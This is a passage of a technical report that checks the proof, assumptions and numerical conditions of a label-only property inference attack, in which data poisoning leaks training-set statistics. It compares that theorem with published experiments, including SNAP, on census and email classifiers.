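The adversary supplies the same poison in either world, but the low-share world has fewer clean records with the property to outweigh it. So θ(t₀) is larger than θ(t₁), and an input whose clean certainty lies between the two thresholds has Bayes label 1 in the low-share world and 0 in the high-share world. For example, with p = 0.1, t₀ = 0.3 and t₁ = 0.7, the thresholds are about 0.37 and 0.16. An input with label 1 in 37% of clean cases has a certainty of 0.26, which lies between them. Its probability of label 1 in the training mixture is 54% in the low-share world and 46% in the high-share world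 (own calculation). The adversary can tell the worlds apart by checking which label the model gives such inputs.

More poison does not always help. Signed certainty never exceeds 1, so the difference disappears once θ(t₁) reaches 1, at p = t₁/(1 + t₁). Every input with the property then has Bayes label 1 in both worlds. Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues (2022) saw this in *SNAP*, a later property inference attack. The accuracy of a version that used only predicted labels rose and then fell as they added poison. They therefore choose p so that the labels flip only in the low-share world.

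The adversary can also poison records without the property, or use label 0. This gives four versions of the attack, each with its own condition. Chase and colleagues poison records with the property when t₀ + t₁ is below 1, and records without it otherwise, on the grounds that it is easier to tie a label to something rare. The thresholds support this rule. The distance between them is

θ(t₀) − θ(t₁) = p(t₁ − t₀) / ((1 − p)·t₀t₁),

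and for poison without the property, (1 − t₀)(1 − t₁) replaces t₀t₁ in the denominator. The first distance is the larger one exactly when t₀ + t₁ < 1 (own derivation). For the label, they choose whichever is less common among the records they poison.

### The excess-risk identity

The threshold describes the Bayes classifier of the mixture, but a real learner only comes close to that classifier's risk. To get from risk to predicted labels, the proof uses the earlier formula for excess risk, an identity that holds for any distribution D and any classifier h. With h* for the Bayes classifier,

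Risk(h, D) − Bayes(D) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ h*(x)} · |crt(x, D)| ],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and the average runs over inputs x.

To prove the identity, fix an input x. If h and h* agree on x, it contributes nothing to the difference in risk. If they disagree, h is wrong exactly when h* is right, which has probability ½ + |crt(x, D)|/2, while h* is wrong with probability ½ − |crt(x, D)|/2. The difference is |crt(x, D)|, and averaging over x gives the result.

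Lecture notes from Ohio State University prove this result in much the same way. *Mathematics of Machine Learning* (Rigollet and Weed, 2015) derives it by subtracting one classifier's risk from the other's, and it is Lemma 15 in Chase and colleagues. The proof assumes only two labels. With three, h and h* could disagree and both be wrong, and the excess risk at x would be the difference between the probabilities of the two labels they predicted.

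By this identity, a limit on excess risk also limits how often the learner disagrees with the Bayes classifier, with each disagreement weighted by how certain the label is. In the training mixture, labels are close to 50/50 only for inputs near the threshold θ(t). The guarantee barely constrains the learner's predictions there, so the attack has to use inputs some distance from both thresholds.

### Theorem 9

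Chase and colleagues fix that distance with a number τ between 0 and 1. Suppose the learner is (ε, δ)-Bayes-optimal for every distribution in D_f. Theorem 9 states that if some τ > 0 satisfies

Pr[ f(x) = 1 and (p + 2τt₁)/(t₁(1 − p)) < crt(x, D) ≤ (p − 2τt₀)/(t₀(1 − p)) ] > 2ε(n)/τ,

with x drawn from the clean inputs, then some adversary wins the game with probability at least 1 − 2δ(n).

The two limits on the certainty are θ(t₁) + 2τ/(1 − p) and θ(t₀) − 2τ/(1 − p), so each lies 2τ/(1 − p) inside the interval between the thresholds. The band is the set of inputs that have the property and whose certainty lies within these limits. Let M be the share of records with the property that fall in the band.

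The proof applies the identity to the training mixture, because the guarantee holds there. At an input with the property, the certainty in the mixture is

crt(x, D̃) = [t(1 − p)·crt(x, D) − p] / [p + t(1 − p)].

This is zero at the threshold. In the band, its absolute value is at least 2τt/[p + t(1 − p)]. It is negative in the low-share world, where the Bayes label is 1, and positive in the high-share world, where the Bayes label is 0.

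The band has probability t·M in the clean data. In the mixture its probability is [p + t(1 − p)]·M, because all the poison has the property and a share M of it falls in the band. Suppose the model departs from the mixture's Bayes classifier on a fraction φ of the band. By the identity, its excess risk is then at least

φ · [p + t(1 − p)]·M · 2τt/[p + t(1 − p)] = 2τ·t·M·φ.

The bracket cancels: poison makes band inputs more frequent in training and lowers the bound on their certainty in the same proportion.

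The guarantee implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ(n), the excess risk on the mixture is at most ε(n). When this holds, φ is at most ε(n)/(2τtM), which is less than one quarter because the theorem assumes that t·M exceeds 2ε(n)/τ. The model therefore gives label 1 to more than three quarters of the band in the low-share world and to less than one quarter of it in the high-share world.

ε(n) and δ(n) do separate jobs here. ε(n) determines whether the condition holds at all, and it plays no part in the probability of winning. δ(n) determines only how often the attack may fail. If δ(n) is 0.25 or more, the promised probability is no better than a coin toss, even if the condition on ε(n) holds comfortably.

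A larger τ means that each departure from the Bayes classifier adds more excess error, but it also narrows the band and so reduces M. If clean certainties are spread evenly between the two thresholds, the best τ removes half of the interval. The largest ε(n) at which the attack still works then grows with the square of the distance between the thresholds (own derivation), so at a given p an adversary needs a much more accurate learner to distinguish close shares than distant ones.

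The condition is also ambiguous, because the probability on its left-hand side is t·M and the theorem doesn't specify which share t to use. The proof requires the inequality to hold in both worlds. It is harder to satisfy in the low-share world, so the safe reading is t₀·M > 2ε(n)/τ (own observation). Measuring the band's probability in data from the high-share world overstates it by a factor of t₁/t₀.

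The original proof in the appendix has two misprints. The inequality that opens the high-share case should refer to inputs the model labels 1, not 0. The text defines excess risk on D, but the proof uses excess risk on the mixture.

### The test by averaging

The adversary still has to find out how the model labels inputs in the band. It draws m inputs at random from the band and queries the model for their labels. If more than half are 1, it guesses t₀, and otherwise t₁.

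If the learner has met its guarantee, the expected average is above 0.75 in the low-share world and below 0.25 in the high-share world. The guess is then wrong only if the observed average differs from its expected value by at least 0.25. By Hoeffding's inequality, this happens with probability at most exp(−2m × 0.25²) = exp(−m/8). With m = 8·ln(1/δ(n)) queries, this bound equals δ(n). Adding the probability δ(n) that the learner misses its guarantee gives the theorem's total of 2δ(n). For δ(n) = 0.05, 24 queries suffice (own calculation).

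Rigollet and Weed prove the inequality by bounding the average of an exponential of the deviation. The inequality applies to any model's answers, provided the adversary picks its queries at random.

Only one of the two δ(n) terms comes from the learner. The adversary can shrink the other as far as it likes by making more queries, so its probability of winning can come arbitrarily close to 1 − δ(n) (own observation). The factor 2 in 2ε(n)/τ arises because Theorem 9 sets γ = ¼ in a more general claim that Chase and colleagues prove first. In that claim, the condition uses ε(n)/(τ(1 − 2γ)), and the model labels as 1 at least a fraction ½ + γ of the band in one world and at most ½ − γ in the other. A smaller γ relaxes the condition towards ε(n)/τ, but the number of queries grows as 1/γ².

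The adversary finds m inputs in the band by drawing about m/M records with the property and keeping those with the right certainty. It has to know the certainty of each record, but it receives only samples from the game. The theorem is an existence result and doesn't include a way to compute the certainties. In the practical version of the attack, Chase and colleagues estimate them with an ensemble of models and replace the simple average with a trained linear model.

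### Two repairs

As noted earlier, the game has exactly pn poisoned records, while the number varies in the mixture. Chase and colleagues pass over this mismatch, but it weakens the guarantee for a learner known only to satisfy Definition 6. Among samples of n independent draws from the mixture, a fraction of roughly 1/√(2πnp(1 − p)) contains exactly pn poisoned records. In the worst case, all the learner's failures fall on those samples, so its failure probability in the game could be √(2πnp(1 − p)) times δ(n). For n = 5,000 and p = 0.1, that factor is about 53. A δ(n) of 0.05 would then guarantee nothing about the game, while a δ(n) of 10⁻⁵ would still limit the failure probability to about 0.0005 (own calculation).

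For ERM over a finite class, the bound given earlier holds unchanged despite the mismatch (own derivation). Hoeffding's inequality requires independent examples, but they don't all have to come from the same distribution. With (1 − p)n clean and pn poisoned records, a rule's expected error rate on the training set equals its risk on the mixture.

The other repair concerns rare properties. If t₀ = 0, the adversary is asking whether the property occurs in the clean data at all, a variant that Chaudhari and colleagues call property existence. This case should be easy, because in the low-share world every training record with the property is poison and carries label 1. But the condition of Theorem 9 cannot hold there, since t₀·M is zero. The problem is that the theorem makes the margin proportional to t.

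A fixed margin s, the same in both worlds, avoids this. Let the band consist of inputs with the property whose certainty is at least (p + s)/(t₁(1 − p)) and at most (p − s)/(t₀(1 − p)), with no upper limit if t₀ = 0 and s ≤ p. Departing from the Bayes classifier on a fraction φ of this band adds at least s·M·φ to the excess risk on the mixture, so the condition becomes

s·M > 4ε(n).

Setting s = 2τt₀ shows that this covers every case in which Theorem 9 applies in both worlds, as well as t₀ = 0 (own derivation). Since s cannot exceed p and M cannot exceed 1, the proof can work only if ε(n) is below p/4. For example, if an adversary supplies 4% of the data, the proof requires a learner whose excess risk on the mixture is provably below 1%.

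### Sufficient but not necessary

The condition in Theorem 9 is sufficient for a leak but not necessary, because a less accurate learner can leak too. Suppose the label-copying learner from the single-input example copies the label of a random training record with the same input. On inputs with the property, it outputs 1 as often as label 1 occurs there in the mixture. That frequency depends on t, and in the example above it is 54% in one world and 46% in the other. About a thousand queries at such inputs, each copying a different training record, would be enough to distinguish the two worlds with 95% confidence (own calculation). The learner leaks because its predictions follow the label frequencies in its data, even though it never reaches a low risk.

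Not every accurate learner leaks, either. Even on the poisoned mixtures, a low ε(n) doesn't guarantee a leak if few inputs lie between the thresholds. Suppose every clean label is certain, so that all certainties are +1 or −1, and θ(t₀) is below 1. The Bayes classifier is then the same in both worlds, and a learner that outputs it reveals nothing. The same can happen with uncertain labels, as in the single-input example, if a learner that ignores the poison is still within ε(n) of Bayes-optimal in both worlds (own observations).

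Chase and colleagues describe the vulnerable inputs as highly uncertain, which is true for modest amounts of poison. If the property is rare enough, inputs whose labels are certain are also vulnerable. Once p exceeds t₀/(1 + t₀), the threshold θ(t₀) is above 1, and even an input that always has label 0 in clean data gets Bayes label 1 in the low-share world. For t₀ = 0.01, this takes just under 1% poison (own calculation).

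An adversary who receives confidence scores as well as labels does not need the poison to change any predicted label. Chaudhari and colleagues assume that a model's confidence in a label equals the label's true probability in the training mixture. With the poison described here, the odds of label 1 then rise from o to o + θ(t)(1 + o) at every input with the property (own calculation), so the confidence scores at those inputs depend on t except where the clean label is already certain to be 1. This assumption is stronger than near-optimality. The notes from Ohio State University prove that if a classifier predicts the label with the higher estimated probability, its excess risk is at most twice the average error of the estimates. Exact probabilities therefore imply zero excess risk, but a classifier can also have zero excess risk with badly wrong probabilities, as long as each one is on the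 correct side of one half.

Chaudhari and colleagues used confidence scores and needed at most eight poisoned records to detect, with over 95% accuracy, whether a property was present. The label-only proof covers eight poisoned records out of n only if ε(n) is below p/4 = 2/n. That is far below the agnostic rate of √(d/n), and for any class with a VC dimension above 2 it is below even the fast rate of d/n (my own comparison, ignoring constants).

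The game allows only two candidate shares, but the threshold could also be used to estimate an unknown share. If the model were exactly the Bayes classifier of the mixture and certainties covered the whole range, the adversary could find the highest clean certainty θ at which an input with the property still gets label 1, and compute the share t = p/((1 − p)θ) (own derivation). Theorem 9 doesn't prove that this works for a near-optimal learner, because the guarantee barely constrains the learner's labels near the threshold. Chaudhari and colleagues instead train models on data with various shares and use binary search to find the share that best reproduces the target model's confidence scores.

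## Checking the conditions with numbers

Chase and colleagues illustrate their attack with p = 0.1, t₀ = 0.3 and t₁ = 0.7. Putting these values into Theorem 9 shows how accurate a learner must be for the proof to apply. The figures in this section are this report's own calculations unless a source is named.

### A worked example

The two thresholds are θ(t₁) = 0.1/(0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.159 and θ(t₀) = 0.1/(0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.370. Chase and colleagues suggest querying inputs with a certainty between about 0.15 and 0.37, which is the whole interval between the thresholds. The theorem covers only part of it, because the margin τ must be positive and removes 2τ/(1 − p) from each end. Nothing is left of the interval once τ reaches p(t₁ − t₀)/(4t₀t₁) ≈ 0.048, so τ must be smaller than that.

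With τ = 0.02, the band runs from about 0.203 to 0.326. An input in the band has label 1 in 34% to 40% of clean cases. Suppose 20% of the records with the property lie in the band. In the low-share world, these records make up 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of all clean records, so the condition 0.06 > 2ε(n)/0.02 requires ε(n) to be below 0.0006. Someone who measured the band in high-share data would find 14% and wrongly conclude that ε(n) only needs to be below 0.0014.

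A better choice of τ hardly helps. If certainties are evenly spread, the best τ is about 0.024, which raises the limit on ε(n) only to 0.00062. The fixed-margin condition from the previous section allows a little more, 0.00086 with s = 0.02.

The 20% figure is an assumption, and the limit on ε(n) is proportional to it. If only 2% of the records with the property were in the band, ε(n) would have to be below 0.00006. Even if every record with the property had the same certainty, in the middle of the interval, the limit would be only about 0.007.

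### How much data the proof needs

Linear rules on nine features have VC dimension d = 10. At the slow rate, ε(n) = √(d/n), reaching ε(n) = 0.0006 takes 10/0.0006² ≈ 28 million examples. At the fast rate, ε(n) = d/n, it takes about 17,000. Both figures leave out constants. The bound used earlier, which includes explicit constants, requires about 5.4 billion examples for δ = 0.01.

The figure of 17,000 examples is too low. The fast rate d/n requires a rule that makes no mistakes on the training mixture, but the attack relies on inputs whose labels are nearly random in that mixture. At the edge of the band, the certainty in the low-share mixture is only 0.032. If every input had at least that certainty, which requires that none lie closer to the threshold than the edge of the band, Massart's condition would give a rate of d/(0.032n). The proof would then need about 510,000 examples.

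A sharper analysis could not close the whole gap if the guarantee must cover every distribution. The lower bound in the earlier table implies that any learner has some distribution on which its average excess risk stays above 0.0006 until n reaches about 800,000.

### How the band narrows and disappears

The thresholds converge as t₀ and t₁ approach each other. The table keeps p = 0.1 and d = 10, uses the best τ for each pair, and assumes certainties are spread as densely as in the worked example.

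| t₀ and t₁ | Thresholds | ε(n) must be below | n at √(d/n) | n at d/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.70 | 0.159 and 0.370 | 0.00062 | 26 million | 16,000 |
| 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.185 and 0.278 | 0.00016 | 405 million | 64,000 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.202 and 0.247 | 0.00004 | 5.8 billion | 240,000 |

The proof needs much less data when t₀ = 0, the property existence case. With p = 0.1 and t₁ = 0.4, the difference between the shares stays at 0.4. With a fixed margin of s = 0.1, every input with the property and a certainty of at least 0.56 is in the band, including inputs whose labels are certain to be 0. If 60% of the records with the property are in the band, ε(n) only has to be below 0.015, and the slow rate reaches that at about 44,000 examples.

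Changing the amount of poison moves both thresholds. For t₀ = 0.3 and t₁ = 0.7, the interval between them widens from 0.10 at p = 0.05 to 0.57 at p = t₀/(1 + t₀) ≈ 0.23, where θ(t₀) reaches 1, the highest possible certainty. More poison then raises only the lower end of the usable interval, so its width falls to 0.39 at p = 0.3, 0.05 at p = 0.4, and zero at p = t₁/(1 + t₁) ≈ 0.41. With a margin of τ = 0.02, the band is already empty at p ≈ 0.395.

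Chase and colleagues link a drop in attack success at high poisoning levels to their theorem by noting that both ends of the band go to infinity as p approaches 1, but the band is already empty when p is well below 1.

A wide interval can contain few inputs. If every clean label were certain, the attack would work only for p between 0.23 and 0.41.

### Choosing the queries

With γ = ¼ and δ = 0.01, the averaging test needs ln(100)/(2γ²) ≈ 37 label queries, and the adversary wins with probability at least 98%. The adversary has to examine about 185 records with the property to find 37 inputs in the band.

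Setting γ = 0.05 instead raises the limit on ε(n) from 0.0006 to about 0.0011. This reduces the number of examples from 28 million to 8.6 million but increases the number of queries from 37 to about 920.

To locate the band, the adversary needs the probability of label 1 at each candidate input on clean data, which the game does not supply. Chase and colleagues estimate it by the fraction of models in their ensemble that predict 1, which is a different quantity. At an input with label 1 in 37% of clean cases, near-optimal models would all predict 0. The estimated certainty would then be 1 instead of the true 0.26, and the attack would discard the input because it keeps only estimates between −0.4 and 0.4. The models' votes split at inputs where small changes in the training data change the prediction. Such inputs may be good queries in practice, but they are not the theorem's band. Averaging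 the models' predicted probabilities would be closer to what the theorem needs, if those probabilities are accurate.

Without assumptions about the distribution, more data may not solve this problem. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) studies confidence intervals for the probability of label 1 that are valid for every distribution. If no single input has positive probability, their average length has a lower bound that does not depend on the sample size. Where label 1 has probability 0.37 at every input, Barber's formula gives an average length of at least 0.86 for a 90% interval. The band in the worked example is 0.06 wide on the same scale. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the difficulty arises because finite data cannot distinguish noisy labels whose probability varies smoothly from nearly noiseless labels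 that vary erratically from one input to the next.

Inputs that repeat are an exception. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) shows that valid intervals can shrink when the features take few enough distinct values, but that the difficulty returns once the number of distinct values is far above n². With ten yes/no features, an adversary can count labels. From about 3,700 records with the same features, the adversary can estimate the certainty there with 95% confidence to within 0.044, the width of the margin in the worked example.

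The averaging test tolerates some badly chosen queries. If fewer than a third of the queries fall outside the band and the rest are a random sample from it, the expected average stays on the correct side of one half in both worlds. If a fifth fall outside, the test needs about 230 queries.

### The fixed number of poisoned records

Fixing the number of poisoned records in the game can multiply δ(n) by up to √(2πnp(1 − p)), as the previous section showed. For p = 0.1, this factor is about 24 at n = 1,000, 98 at 17,000 and 4,000 at 28 million. *Testing Independence of Exchangeable Random Variables* (2022) uses a similar "fudge factor", √(2πn), to pass from a random sample size to a fixed one.

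Whether the factor matters depends on how fast δ(n) falls. If the only known bound is δ(n) = 1/√n, the factor cancels it, and the failure probability in the game could be 0.75 at every sample size. But *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that many learners have failure probabilities that are exponentially small in the sample size. For those learners, the factor has little effect.

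Reducing δ also requires only modestly more data, because δ usually enters the sample complexity only through a logarithm. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) proves a bound of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² for a known distribution of inputs, even when the adversary corrupts examples after seeing them. With d = 10, ε = 0.0006 and δ = 0.01, this expression is about 41 million. Making δ small enough to absorb the factor raises it to about 65 million, an increase that matters far less than the unknown constants in the bound.

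The gap is therefore a flaw in the proof as written, but it rarely affects the conclusion. The simplest fix is to change the game so that each record is poisoned independently with probability p. Statisticians call this Huber contamination, and Definition 6 then applies exactly. This version suits an open stream of data better than a group of companies with fixed contributions.

Another fix is to keep the game and prove the guarantee directly for fixed shares of clean and poisoned records, as the previous section did for ERM over a finite class. For infinite classes, *Generalization Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (2013) gives the inequalities needed for independent examples from several distributions. *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (Ben-David et al.) similarly bounds the error of a model that minimizes a weighted combination of its error rates on two samples.

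Discarding data at random can also help. *Breaking the 1/√n Barrier* (2018) does this to convert between random and fixed sample sizes, which changes the error rates only by a constant factor. In the property inference game, the total number of records is fixed and the number of poisoned records has to vary. If the learner trains on n records chosen at random from a larger set of m, the number of poisoned records varies almost as it would under independent draws.

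Blanc and colleagues (2025) use this method to pass from a fixed number of corrupted examples to a random one, which adds at most n/√m + n/m to the failure probability. To keep this bound below 0.01 at n = 17,000, m would have to be about 2.9 trillion. But the bound allows for an adversary who sees the sample. For the data-oblivious adversary in this game, the addition is about 0.24n/m by a normal approximation, so about 410,000 records would be enough.

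This repair is unnecessary for learners where replacing a clean record with a poisoned one never makes label 1 less likely on inputs with the property. A majority vote within each combination of features is one example. In the low-share world, the attack on such a learner is at least as likely to fail with fewer than pn poisoned records as with exactly pn. At least half of all independent samples contain pn or fewer poisoned records, so the failure probability at exactly pn is at most 2δ(n). The same argument works in the high-share world with samples that contain pn or more.

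### A checklist

Similar arguments appear outside property inference. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) proves one for membership tests, which try to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. The better a test does on clean data, the more exposed it is to poisoning, provided that the attack's own error is small. Anyone judging an argument of this form should check six things:

- Covered distributions: the guarantee has to hold on every training mixture that the proof uses, with any approximation error included in ε(n). A guarantee on clean data is not enough.
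- Uniformity: the same ε(n) and δ(n) have to apply to all of those mixtures. A rate with an unknown constant for each distribution proves nothing at a given n.
- Margin: ignoring the poison has to cost the learner a definite amount of excess risk on the mixture.
- Mass: enough inputs have to lie inside the margin, measured in the world where they are rarest.
- Sample size: the available n has to bring ε(n) below the limit with constants included, at a rate that holds for noisy labels. The way the game samples its data also has to match the guarantee.
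- The adversary's knowledge: a proof that some adversary wins may assume label probabilities that no real adversary can estimate.

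## Comparing the theorem with experiments

Chase and colleagues tested their attack in 2021 on two datasets. The first, Census, has 299,285 US census records from 1994 and 1995, each with 41 attributes. Models trained on it predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The second, Enron, has 33,717 emails from that company, and models trained on it use the words in an email to separate spam from legitimate mail. The training sets were small, usually 1,000 records for Census and 2,000 for Enron. Most of the models were logistic regressions, which fit the logistic model described earlier.

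The adversary made 1,000 label queries on Census and 500 on Enron. It trained the linear model that replaces the averaging test using the answers of shadow models, which are practice models it built from its own data. Each shadow model's training data had a known share of records with the property and contained the same poison. Most results are averages over five repetitions. The table gives the attack's accuracy on Census, where 0.5 is a blind guess.

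| Property | Shares to tell apart | No poison | Low poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random feature | 5% and 15% | 0.50 | 1.00 (at 5%) | 1.00 |
| Women | 40% and 60% | 0.61 | 0.99 (at 3%) | 1.00 |
| Black people | 10% and 25% | 0.55 | 0.97 (at 5%) | 0.98 |

The adversary used 1,000 shadow models without poison, 100 at low poisoning rates and 50 at 10%, so using more shadow models doesn't explain the gain. On Enron, the tasks were to tell whether 30% or 70% of emails had a random feature, and whether 5% or 10% had negative sentiment. Accuracy on these tasks also reached about 0.9 or more with 10% poison.

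The random feature is the clearest test because it is unrelated to income, so a model trained on clean data should not reflect how common it is. An earlier attack by Ganju and colleagues, which uses the model's weights instead of poison, scored 0.96 on gender and 0.95 on race but only 0.52 on the random feature. With poison, an attacker who saw only the model's labels could infer how common the random feature was.

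### Training size, network depth and excess poison

Theorem 9 implies that the attack should improve as ε(n) and δ(n) shrink. Chase and colleagues varied the training set from 100 to 1,500 records, and the attack's accuracy rose with size, although they repeated this experiment only twice. The trend is weak evidence for the theorem in particular, because more data helps the attack against any learner whose output follows the label frequencies. For example, with 5% poison on the random Census feature, and assuming that 10% of clean records have a high income, label 1 makes up about 56% of the training records with the feature in the low-share world and 33% in the high-share world. The standard deviations of these percentages across samples are about 4 and 2 percentage points with 1,000 training records, but about 12 and 7 points with 100, which makes the two worlds harder to tell apart (own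 calculation).

The theorem also suggests that models which generalize worse should leak less. The researchers trained networks of increasing depth on 1,000 Census records. Attack accuracy fell from 1.0 with one hidden layer to 0.97, 0.94, 0.88 and 0.81 with five. When they trained the five-layer network on 10,000 records, attack accuracy rose to 0.92, but they also raised the number of shadow models from 600 to 1,000. In their other tests, accuracy levelled off at about 500 shadow models, so the larger training set probably caused most of the increase. A deeper network may also vary more between training runs, which would make it harder for the adversary to learn from shadow models, regardless of the network's excess risk.

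Chaudhari and colleagues provide better evidence because they also measured the quality of the models. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. When they went from one layer to two, the F1 score and the attack's accuracy both rose. With more layers, the networks overfitted and both fell. The attack was at least 17% less accurate on six layers than on two. Neither group measured excess risk on the training mixture, which is different from an F1 score.

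The third prediction is that too much poison should reduce accuracy. For the random Enron feature, accuracy began to fall at about 30% poison. The thresholds derived earlier give more specific predictions. The interval between them is widest at a poison share of p = t₀/(1 + t₀) and vanishes at p = t₁/(1 + t₁). The table lists both shares for all five tasks (own calculations). For gender, they are 40% and 60% whichever gender the adversary poisons.

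| Task | Interval widest | Interval gone | Reported effect of more poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron, random feature | 23% | 41% | Decline from about 30% |
| Enron, negative sentiment | 4.8% | 9.1% | Decline within the tested range, up to 20% |
| Census, random feature | 4.8% | 13% | No decline reported up to 20% |
| Census, race | 9.1% | 20% | No decline reported up to 20% |
| Census, gender | 29% | 38% | No decline reported up to 20% |

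The two declines on Enron are consistent with the theorem. Chase and colleagues attribute the early decline for sentiment to a weak signal, because sentiment is not a feature and the two shares are close together. A simpler explanation, based on the thresholds, is that negative emails are rare, so a modest amount of poison outnumbers them in both worlds.

The result for the random Census feature does not fit the theorem. Above 13% poison, a Bayes-optimal model would give label 1 to every record with the feature in both worlds, so an attacker could not tell the worlds apart, yet the attack kept working. A likely reason is that logistic regression adds the same amount to the log-odds of every record with the feature, while the poison raises low odds proportionally more than high ones. The fitted model therefore gives some records the wrong Bayes label, and the number of these errors depends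 on the share of records with the feature. If so, the attack works at that level of poison because the model is not near-optimal (own analysis).

### Why the attack works at small sample sizes

In the worked example of the previous section, the proof needed millions of examples at the slow rate, while these attacks succeeded with 1,000. A gap would remain even if every record in the poisoned group had exactly the certainty that suits the proof best. At the low poison levels in the first table, the proof would then require an excess risk below 0.63% for the random feature, 0.54% for race and 0.15% for gender. But by the lower bound quoted earlier, any learner whose rules are linear in 41 numerical attributes has some distribution on which its average excess risk at 1,000 records is at least about 3.5% (own calculations).

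Loose bounds on ε(n) probably explain only part of the mismatch. The bounds cover the worst distribution, and the Census data is surely easier. But for the gender attack to follow from the theorem, the logistic regression's risk would have to be within 0.15 percentage points of the Bayes risk, even if the certainties were arranged ideally. A model with more than 40 weights trained on 1,000 records is unlikely to be that close.

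A second and more important source of slack is that the proof limits only the total error, so it must allow for a learner that makes all its errors on exactly the inputs the adversary queries. A real learner spreads its errors around. The attack only requires the model to adapt at the queried inputs. For the random feature, the model must reflect the difference between 56% and 33% in one group's label frequencies, which a crude learner can do with one or two hundred records from that group. The label-copying learner described earlier leaks in the same way despite its high risk. This local adaptation explains the attack's success on the random feature better than near-optimality does.

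The simplicity of the models also helped. Logistic regression has a separate weight for the random feature, for gender and for race, so the poison can move the whole group's predictions by changing one weight. The decline from 1.0 to 0.81 with depth is consistent with this. But the attack doesn't need a dedicated weight, since it also worked for sentiment, which has none. The model doesn't have to be small either. Chaudhari and colleagues report results for the 2021 attack on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, trained to detect smiles in photographs of celebrities. The attacker had to determine whether 30% or 70% of the faces were male, and the attack's accuracy was 73% without poison, 92% with 5% poison and 97% with 10%.

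The experiments are good evidence that poisoning reveals shares. They don't confirm the theorem's claim that low excess risk leads to a leak, because no one measured excess risk and the attack worked in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

### SNAP and confidence scores

SNAP, the attack by Chaudhari and colleagues, assumes that the model's confidence scores are the true label probabilities in the training mixture. As described earlier, this assumption is stronger than near-optimality, and it lets the researchers calculate how far poison moves the scores.

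The adversary takes records that have the property and the group's more common label, and switches them to the less common one. Let π be the share of the group's clean records with the more common label, and define

a = p / (π·t·(1 − p)).

At every input in the group, the ratio of poisoned records to clean records with the common label in the training mixture is then a. If o is the clean odds of the less common label, the poison raises these odds to o + a (own derivation). The published theorem has o + a(1 + o) instead, because its proof treats every clean record at the input as having the common label. The two formulas nearly agree where the label is almost certain. Where the less common label has probability 20%, the published one overstates the increase by a quarter. The reasoning behind the attack still holds after the correction, because a is inversely proportional to t in both versions,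 and the odds rise more in the low-share world.

For example, suppose the adversary wants to tell a share of 1% from one of 3.5% and contributes 0.4% of the data. If the common label has probability 95% both in the group as a whole and at the queried input, a is about 0.42 in the low-share world and 0.12 in the high-share world. The model's confidence in the less common label rises from 5% to 32% in the low-share world and to 15% in the high-share world. Both stay below one half, so someone who saw only labels would notice no difference at this input. To flip the label in the low-share world but not in the high-share world, the adversary would have to contribute between about 0.9% and 3.1% of the data (own calculations).

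In practice, the adversary trains at most four shadow models for each world and queries them with records from the group. It converts their confidence scores into log-odds (logits), fits a bell curve to the logits from each world, and finds the cut-off that best separates the two curves. It then queries the target model about 1,000 times and guesses the world whose side of the cut-off contains most of the resulting logits. Earlier attacks needed hundreds of shadow models because they used each one as a single training example. SNAP pools the logits of many records from each model, so even one or two models give a usable estimate of the curve.

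Chaudhari and colleagues tested the example's shares, 1% and 3.5%, for women in sales jobs. At 0.4% poison, the attack was 96% accurate. They attribute this result to the Census dataset in their introduction, but their detailed results are for Adult, a smaller census dataset with 48,842 records. Each accuracy figure averages 1,000 observations from 100 target models, with ten sets of queries each, so the observations are not all independent. For the same task with labels only, their theory suggested 1.23% poison, and the attack reached 98% accuracy. The 1.23% figure is inside the range calculated above.

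Because a depends on p/t, a given amount of poison has more effect on a smaller group. They used this to attack common properties by poisoning only a subgroup. They needed 5% poison to tell with 90% accuracy whether white men made up 15% or 30% of the data, but only 1% when they poisoned just the white men who had never married. This works only if the subgroup's share of the data rises and falls with the whole group's.

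The measured means and variances of the logits agreed closely with the theory for the two plotted properties. This is evidence about how poison shifts the scores, but it doesn't establish that a clean model's scores equal the true probabilities, because the calculation starts from the clean logits. The attack depends less on the assumption than the theory does, since the adversary can use shadow models to measure directly where the logits lie in each world.

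The method for estimating an unknown share worked well for rarer groups. With 1% poison, the average estimate for people in the construction industry was 3.1%, and the true share was 3.0%. The results for common groups are less certain evidence that the method works. The estimate for women was 50.0% at 5% poison, against a true share of 52.1%, but the search starts at 50% and stops once enough of the logits overlap. For people in private employment, with a true share of 40%, the estimate was 50.0% at 0%, 1% and 3% poison, and 40.0% only at 5%. An estimate equal to the starting point may mean that the search never moved from there (own observation).

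### Why the 2021 attack scored lower in a rerun

Chaudhari and colleagues also ran the 2021 attack for comparison. With 3% poison, it was only 57% accurate on gender, while Chase and colleagues had reported 99%. The original code was not public, so Chaudhari's group wrote its own version with help from the original researchers, who confirmed that the settings were similar.

The original task was to distinguish a 40% share of women from 60%, while the rerun used 30% and 50%. By the theorem's thresholds, this change should have made the attack easier, because the interval between the thresholds is 60% wider for the second pair at the same p (own calculation). But it might also have made the attack harder by changing whose records are poisoned. Under the rule of Chase and colleagues, the attacker uses poisoned records of men in the original task and of women in the rerun. If fewer women have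 attributes that put them near the income cut-off, the wider interval could contain fewer useful inputs. The rerun also used 1,500 training records instead of 1,000, which should have helped the attack.

A general fault in the new code is unlikely to be the whole explanation. On race, the original experiment and the rerun both used shares of 10% and 25%, and in one comparison the rerun reached 97% accuracy with 3.7% poison, close to the original result of 97% with 5%. In another comparison, the rerun reached only 58% with 2% poison, so accuracy may change steeply in this range and small differences in set-up could matter. On gender, however, the rerun reached only 70% even with 4.5% poison.

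The original 99% accuracy is also hard to explain from the poisoned labels alone. With 1,000 training records, 30 poisoned ones join about 388 or 582 clean records of the same gender. If 10% of those clean records have a high income, 16.5% of all records of that gender have label 1 in one world and 14.4% in the other. An adversary who knew only this percentage would guess the right world about 78% of the time (own calculation). The remaining accuracy would have to come from other traces of gender in the model, which the attack on the weights by Ganju and colleagues shows to exist. Until someone reruns the original task with the original shares, the 99% is less well established than the result for the random feature.

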